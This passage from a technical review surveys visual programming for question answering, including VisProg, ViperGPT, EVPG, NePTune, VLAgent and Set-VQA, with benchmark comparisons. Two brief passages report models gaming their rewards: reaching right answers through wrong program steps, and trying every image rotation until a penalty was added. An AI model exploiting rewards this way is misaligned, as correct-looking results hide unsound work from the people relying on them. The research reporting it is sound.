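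Other recent systems train the model that assigns the work. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates only this model, using reinforcement learning with rewards for the result, the cost and the quality of the plan. This is close to the joint training that the 2020 paper proposed, except that the answering modules stay fixed. In *Uno-Orchestra* (2026), the trained model can also answer directly without decomposing the question, which may avoid the losses that Madhwal and colleagues found.

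A system can produce good sub-questions and still combine the answers incorrectly. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) examined a system that translates questions into database queries. Human judges accepted 96.9% of its 258 sub-questions, but it still failed when combining the partial queries. One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, together with each state's rank by average bridge age. The system has to compute the ranks over all states before it selects the 15. It identified the right sub-tasks, but its combined query did not keep the ranking across all states.

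## What changes when a language model writes the program?

A Text Modular Network can send its sub-questions only to systems that answer questions or do simple arithmetic. A visual program can call any function, such as an object detector, an image cropper or a web search, and pass the result to the next line. Most work on visual programs builds on two systems, VisProg and ViperGPT, which appeared within four months of each other.

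### From question to code to answer

In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) use GPT-3 to write the programs for their system, VisProg. The prompt contains example questions, each with a human-written program, followed by the new question. GPT-3 follows the examples to write a program for the new question, without receiving the image. Each line of the program calls one module, gives its inputs and stores the output under a name that later lines can use. VisProg has 20 modules, which include trained vision models, image operations and Python functions.

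One question asks whether a small truck is to the left or to the right of the people wearing helmets. The program works in four steps:

1. An object detector finds the people wearing helmets and returns a box around them.
2. A cropping function cuts out the part of the image to the left of the box.
3. A vision model checks that part for a small truck.
4. The program answers "left" if there is one and "right" otherwise.

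If the third step misses a truck on the left, the program answers "right" and gives no sign that anything went wrong.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) prompts Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, with a list of functions. For each function, the prompt gives the name, input and output types, a plain-language description and some examples of use, but not the code inside it. Codex then writes ordinary Python, including the loops and if/then steps that Johnson and colleagues suggested for CLEVR programs in 2017.

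In one example, a picture shows two children and eight muffins, and the question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. Reduced to its essentials, the program is:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

`find` calls GLIP, a pretrained object detector, which returns eight boxes for the muffins and two for the children. `len` counts the items in a list, and `//` divides and drops any remainder, so the answer is 4. The question doesn't mention division, so Codex had to infer it from the word "fair". Python does the division without error, but the two counts depend entirely on GLIP. If GLIP missed one muffin, 7 // 2 would give 3. If it found one muffin twice, 9 // 2 would still give 4, so the mistake wouldn't show in the answer.

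### What the language model replaces

Earlier module networks needed modules, a layout and a training signal for both. In a visual program, a language model that learned to code from public examples writes the layout, and the modules are existing models, often trained on labelled data. Neither VisProg nor ViperGPT trains anything on the task itself, so the language model and the modules cannot reinforce each other's errors, but they also cannot learn from the answers.

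The designer's work shifts to choosing functions, describing them and writing example programs for the prompt. For VisProg, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 GQA questions and 16 NLVR2 sentences, and accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt. On a sample of GQA questions, VisProg scored 48.2% with one prompt of 24 examples, while ViLT, the question-answering model it calls as a module, scored 47.8% on its own. A majority vote over five prompts raised VisProg's score to 50.5%, and a single prompt with 20 hand-picked examples reached 50.0%.

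The benefit is clearer on NLVR2, because ViLT accepts only one image at a time. The program queries ViLT about each of the two photographs and combines the answers in a logical expression. This method scored 62.4% without training on pairs of images, while a version of ViLT trained on NLVR2 scored 76.3%.

Surís and colleagues chose different functions for each task. For GQA they added `simple_query`, which sends a question to BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images. For OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, they added a function that queries GPT-3 for facts. They write that running the code "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This holds for the division in the muffin program, but `find` can still return the wrong boxes. Because a program can pass it the whole question, `simple_query` resembles the `extract-answer` module that made Text-NMN's other modules worse.

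### Where ViperGPT's gains come from

ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA and 51.9% on OK-VQA, compared with 44.7% and 45.9% for BLIP-2 alone. BLIP-2 is one of ViperGPT's modules, so in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) tested how much the rest of the system adds. The published ViperGPT scores on GQA and OK-VQA averaged 8.7 points higher than BLIP-2's scores in their own runs. When they gave ViperGPT the full list of functions for every dataset, instead of a selection for each one, it scored 0.8 points lower than BLIP-2.

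Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that ViperGPT's gains came from choosing modules for each task. This is probably the main reason, but they could not rerun the original setup because Surís and colleagues had not released the task-specific prompts, so some of the drop may come from other differences between the two implementations. Khandelwal and colleagues also measured BLIP-2 at three to five points below its published scores, which makes the original gain look larger than the 4.7-point average that Surís and colleagues reported.

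They then removed parts of the system. For GQA and OK-VQA, the table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct. It gives multiple-choice accuracy for A-OKVQA, which needs common sense and outside knowledge, and ScienceQA, which has school science questions.

| | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 51.1 | 59.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 52.6 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
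| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |
| Plain-language sub-questions to BLIP-2 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept most of its score on GQA and OK-VQA and did better on the multiple-choice tests than with all its modules. Khandelwal and colleagues note that its programs often only call BLIP-2 once, so composition may add nothing in those cases. The large gap on A-OKVQA between BLIP-2 alone and ViperGPT may simply come from how their answers were chosen. BLIP-2 alone picked the option it rated most probable, while a language model matched ViperGPT's output to the nearest option.

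It is more surprising that ViperGPT did so well without BLIP-2, its only function for describing an image in words. Khandelwal and colleagues see this as robustness, because other modules can take over. But programs can also return a fixed answer or query a language model that doesn't receive the image, so some of the correct answers may be guesses based on the question's wording.

Programs also crashed more often on unfamiliar kinds of question. Runtime errors stopped at most 4% of programs on the four datasets with open-ended answers, but 12% on multiple-choice A-OKVQA and 18% on ScienceQA. Adding examples from each dataset to the prompt raised scores on familiar datasets by about two points but lowered the open-ended score on A-OKVQA by 11 points.

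### Training vision models through the program

When a visual program runs but gives a wrong answer, the fault can be in the code or in a vision model. In 2022, Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 examples per task and found that wrong programs were the largest source of error on GQA, at 16% of examples. On NLVR2, they estimated that a better question-answering model could raise accuracy by up to 24 points.

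By contrast, *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* found very few wrong programs in December 2025, even on GQA. The two checks used different language models, GPT-3 in 2022 and then DeepSeek-V3, and better program writing is a likely reason for the change. Once most programs are right, the vision models are the obvious part to improve, but the datasets label only final answers. VisProg also keeps only each model's top answer, so backpropagation cannot pass through the program.

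The 2025 method, called EVPG, keeps all the probabilities. It treats the program as a graph, in which each variable depends on its inputs and on the weights of the model that produced it. If a detector proposes several boxes k for an object O in image I, and a question-answering model then answers question Q about the cropped image I_k, the probability of answer a is:

p(a) = Σ_k p_vqa(a | I_k, Q) · p_loc(k | I, O)

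Suppose the detector assigns probability 0.6 to the right box and 0.4 to a wrong one, and the question-answering model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8 for the crop from the right box and 0.1 for the crop from the wrong one. Then p(yes) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. This result changes smoothly with the outputs of both models, so training can adjust both.

The last line of a program usually combines answers with "and", "or" or "not", and each has its own formula. For "or", it is:

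p(A or B) = 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

In the earlier example about a plastic laptop or chair, the vision model gave "yes" a probability of 0.30 for the laptop. If it gave the chair 0.10, the program would answer "yes" with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. The correct answer is "yes", so training raises both probabilities. It pushes the laptop's up more strongly, by a ratio of 0.9 to 0.7, but it raises the chair's even if the chair is wooden. Other questions have to correct that error, as in any training that uses only answers. In the actual example, training raised the laptop's "yes" to 0.99.

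The table gives VisProg's accuracy before and after this training, with each of two question-answering models. Open Images here is a set of questions about photographs from the Open Images collection.

| | GQA | NLVR2 | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 51.0 → 54.7 | 73.6 → 81.2 | 44.9 → 64.9 |
| InternVL1.5-2B | 56.3 → 58.9 | 78.2 → 80.5 | 40.6 → 85.1 |

The gains on GQA and NLVR2 are between 2.3 and 7.6 points, but the gain on Open Images is 44.5 points, so large that better vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model may also have learned the form of the expected answers, since the study's error categories include answers that mean the right thing but don't match the label. The study doesn't compare this result with training the same model directly on Open Images questions.

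Training starts with programs that call one vision model and adds longer ones in stages, up to four calls. Without this order, the gain for BLIP on GQA fell from 3.7 to 2.3 points. The researchers also deliberately damaged some training programs by swapping modules or their inputs. Damaging 20% of the programs lowered the gain on GQA by only 0.1 points, and damaging half still left a gain of 2.6. Training therefore tolerates bad programs, but the results also suggest that part of the gain does not depend on the steps being right.

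InternVL1.5 transferred somewhat better to Open Images when trained in this way on GQA than when trained to answer GQA questions directly. Its Open Images score rose from 40.6% to 44.7% with the program, and from 41.0% to 42.7% with direct training. The program probably helps because it reduces different questions to similar small ones, such as what the person in a cropped image is wearing.

*NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) also keeps the uncertainty. Its language model writes Python programs that call a vision-language model to score simple statements about each object, such as "the object in the red box is brown". The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The program combines scores with fuzzy logic, using the smaller score for "and" and the larger for "or". For example, an object that scores 0.9 for "brown" and 0.8 for "dog" scores 0.8 for "brown dog". The program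 counts objects by adding up their scores, as Sum-count did on NLVR2, and has the same weakness.

Fine-tuning through the program worked well with little data. The task was to locate the object a phrase describes in images from a video game (the Ref-GTA dataset). Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised a one-billion-parameter model from 34.9% to 69.9% when it trained and ran inside the program, and from 1.6% to 32.6% without a program.

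### Checking and repairing programs

A system can also check a program for mistakes before running it, which takes less computation than Panagopoulou and colleagues' method of testing several candidate programs on generated images. *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VLAgent, which makes such checks. Its parser looks for modules or inputs that don't exist and for some common errors of logic, then repairs them.

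GPT-3.5 wrote a program to answer whether two people in a picture have the same gender. The program found the people but cropped the image to the detector's highest-rated box both times, so it checked the girl's gender twice and answered "yes". The repaired program crops to the two highest-rated boxes, one for each person, and answers "no".

VLAgent checks the program's answer as well. One model captions the image, and a language model compares the caption with the answer. If the caption clearly supports a different answer, VLAgent uses that one instead. It can also combine the outputs of several detectors and question-answering models.

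Accuracy on GQA with programs from GPT-3.5 rose from 54.4% to 58.9% with the parser and the caption check, and to 61.9% with the combined models. Xu and colleagues did not measure the parser's contribution separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better programs. The caption check can also improve the score by giving the system a second answer that does not come from the program. The checks helped most when the programs were poor. With GLM4-9B, a small language model, accuracy on NLVR2 rose from 19.2% to 58.6%.

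The parser takes less than two milliseconds per question, while the caption check takes about four seconds. All the checks together raise the time per question from 3.2 to 7.5 seconds, or to 5.1 if some steps run in parallel.

### Training a model to write the programs

Questions with many nested steps are harder to program. In *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) study questions about sets of objects, such as which soda on a shelf has the least sugar. Their dataset, Set-VQA, has 110,000 examples with correct programs. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, to copy these programs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

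When rewarded only for right answers, the model answered 86.1% of questions correctly, but only 79.5% of its programs exactly matched the reference program. So for at least 6.6% of questions, a different program gave the right answer. Some of these programs may be equally valid, but others probably reached the right answer through wrong steps.

Cheng and colleagues replaced this reward with one that runs every part of the program and compares the objects it selects, O, with those that the matching part of the correct program selects, O_ref:

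J = |O ∩ O_ref| / |O ∪ O_ref|

If the correct filter selects four sodas, and the model's filter selects three of them and a juice, the two sets share three objects out of five, so J is 0.6. An algorithm pairs up the parts of the two programs to make the total as high as possible. With this reward, 95.1% of programs matched and 93.8% of answers were right. On five program structures missing from training, accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 74.5% for the answer-only reward.

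Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about ten times larger and was not trained on this dataset, scored 38.6% when asked the questions directly. Adding the facts the program can look up, such as sugar content, to its prompt raised its score only to 42.1%. But Cheng and colleagues designed the dataset around their program language and did not train a model to answer the same questions directly, so the gap reflects both the benefit of programs and the benefit of training on this kind of question.

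Here the programs cause more errors than the vision models. With perfect object detection, accuracy rose only from 93.8% to 95.1%, so program errors account for the remaining 4.9% of wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues call perception the new bottleneck, which contradicts these figures. Answer accuracy fell to 85.1% on the most deeply nested programs. The contrast with VisProg probably arises because GQA programs usually need only a few calls.

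### Programs against direct answers

A fair test of composition has the same vision-language model answer both ways. The table combines two such tests. The InternVL1.5-2B scores come from the EVPG study, and the rest come from Kamali and Kordjamshidi. None of the scores come from models trained through the program.

| Task | Model | Asked directly (%) | Through a program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | InternVL1.5-2B | 63.2 | 56.3 |
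| CLEVR | InternVL2.5-8B | 90.3 | 92.7 |
| CLEVR, counting only | InternVL2.5-8B | 74.6 | 87.1 |
| CLEVR, comparing attributes only | InternVL2.5-8B | 98.6 | 91.9 |
| CLEVR | Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.6 | 82.6 |
| Visual matrix puzzles | InternVL2.5-8B | 47.0 | 80.0 |
| Locating a described object in CLEVR scenes | InternVL2.5-8B | 27.0 | 91.0 |
| Locating a described object in photographs (Ref-Adv) | InternVL2.5-8B | 76.1 | 71.6 |
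| Locating a described object in game images (Ref-GTA) | InternVL2.5-8B | 7.0 | 69.7 |

Programs helped with counting, puzzles and finding objects in unfamiliar kinds of images, but they hurt on everyday questions about photographs and on comparing attributes. Kamali and Kordjamshidi trace the trouble with comparing attributes to individual steps of the program, where the vision-language models are weak at judging whether two marked objects have the same size or colour. Qwen2-VL was especially weak at this, which may explain why its CLEVR score fell by 11 points.

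The large gains in locating objects come partly from Grounding DINO, the detector that proposes boxes in NePTune. The vision-language model then only has to score those boxes, whereas on its own it has to produce coordinates. But on the game images, the combination did far better than either Grounding DINO alone (27.9%) or InternVL2.5 alone (7.0%). On Ref-Adv, an extra check of the chosen object raised the program's score to 78.1%, two points above the direct answer.

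Strong vision-language models that answer directly still outperform VLAgent on general questions, even though VLAgent has several checks. On GQA, VLAgent scored 61.9%, well below Phi-3.5 (72.7%) and MiniCPM-V-4.5 (70.8%). But on NLVR2, where the answer depends on two photographs, VLAgent scored 74.1% and Phi-3.5 scored 64.5%.

### Models that use tools as they reason

Vision-language models that call tools as they reason, such as CodeV, have no fixed program, but they too need tools that do something they cannot do well themselves. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) notes that enlarging part of an image often adds only 2 to 5% accuracy, and that reinforcement learning without tools can match this gain.

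Guo and colleagues found a greater need for code when images have the wrong orientation. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, GPT-4o fell from 83.1% to 12.9% when the image was flipped vertically, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.1% to 41.3%. The researchers trained Qwen models to write code that restores the image before answering, and rewarded them for using the required operations. The rewards also led the models to try every rotation in turn, so the researchers added a penalty for unnecessary steps.

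Correct tool output helps only if the model can interpret it. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (Janjua, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. Models received either the tool's raw output, such as a depth map image, or a short text summary of it. The paper calls these summaries "perception programs", although they contain no code to run. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four of the six tasks.

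| | Camera movement | Relative depth | Jigsaw | Object location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 41.4 | 52.4 | 76.0 | 58.2 |
| with raw tool output | 45.1 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 59.0 |
| with a text summary | 86.5 | 81.5 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 48.1 | 57.8 | 78.0 | 70.5 |
| with raw tool output | 33.8 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 57.4 |
| with a text summary | 63.9 | 77.7 | 96.7 | 77.1 |

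Raw output lowered the score in three of these eight comparisons, while the summary raised it in all eight. In a separate test, GPT-5 Mini had to rank regions from near to far using a depth map. Its agreement with the true order fell towards zero as the map was divided more finely. A visual program avoids this problem when ordinary code handles the numbers, so the language model doesn't have to read them from a picture.

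The summaries also include some of the reasoning needed to answer. For the jigsaw, they give scores for how well each candidate piece matches the edges of the gap, so the model mainly has to compare these scores. For camera movement, they show whether each part of the image moved left or right. InternVL3.5-4B, a far smaller model, scored 94.7% on that task with the summary, more than either larger model. Janjua and colleagues also chose the tool for each task by hand, so their results do not show whether a model could choose the right tool itself.
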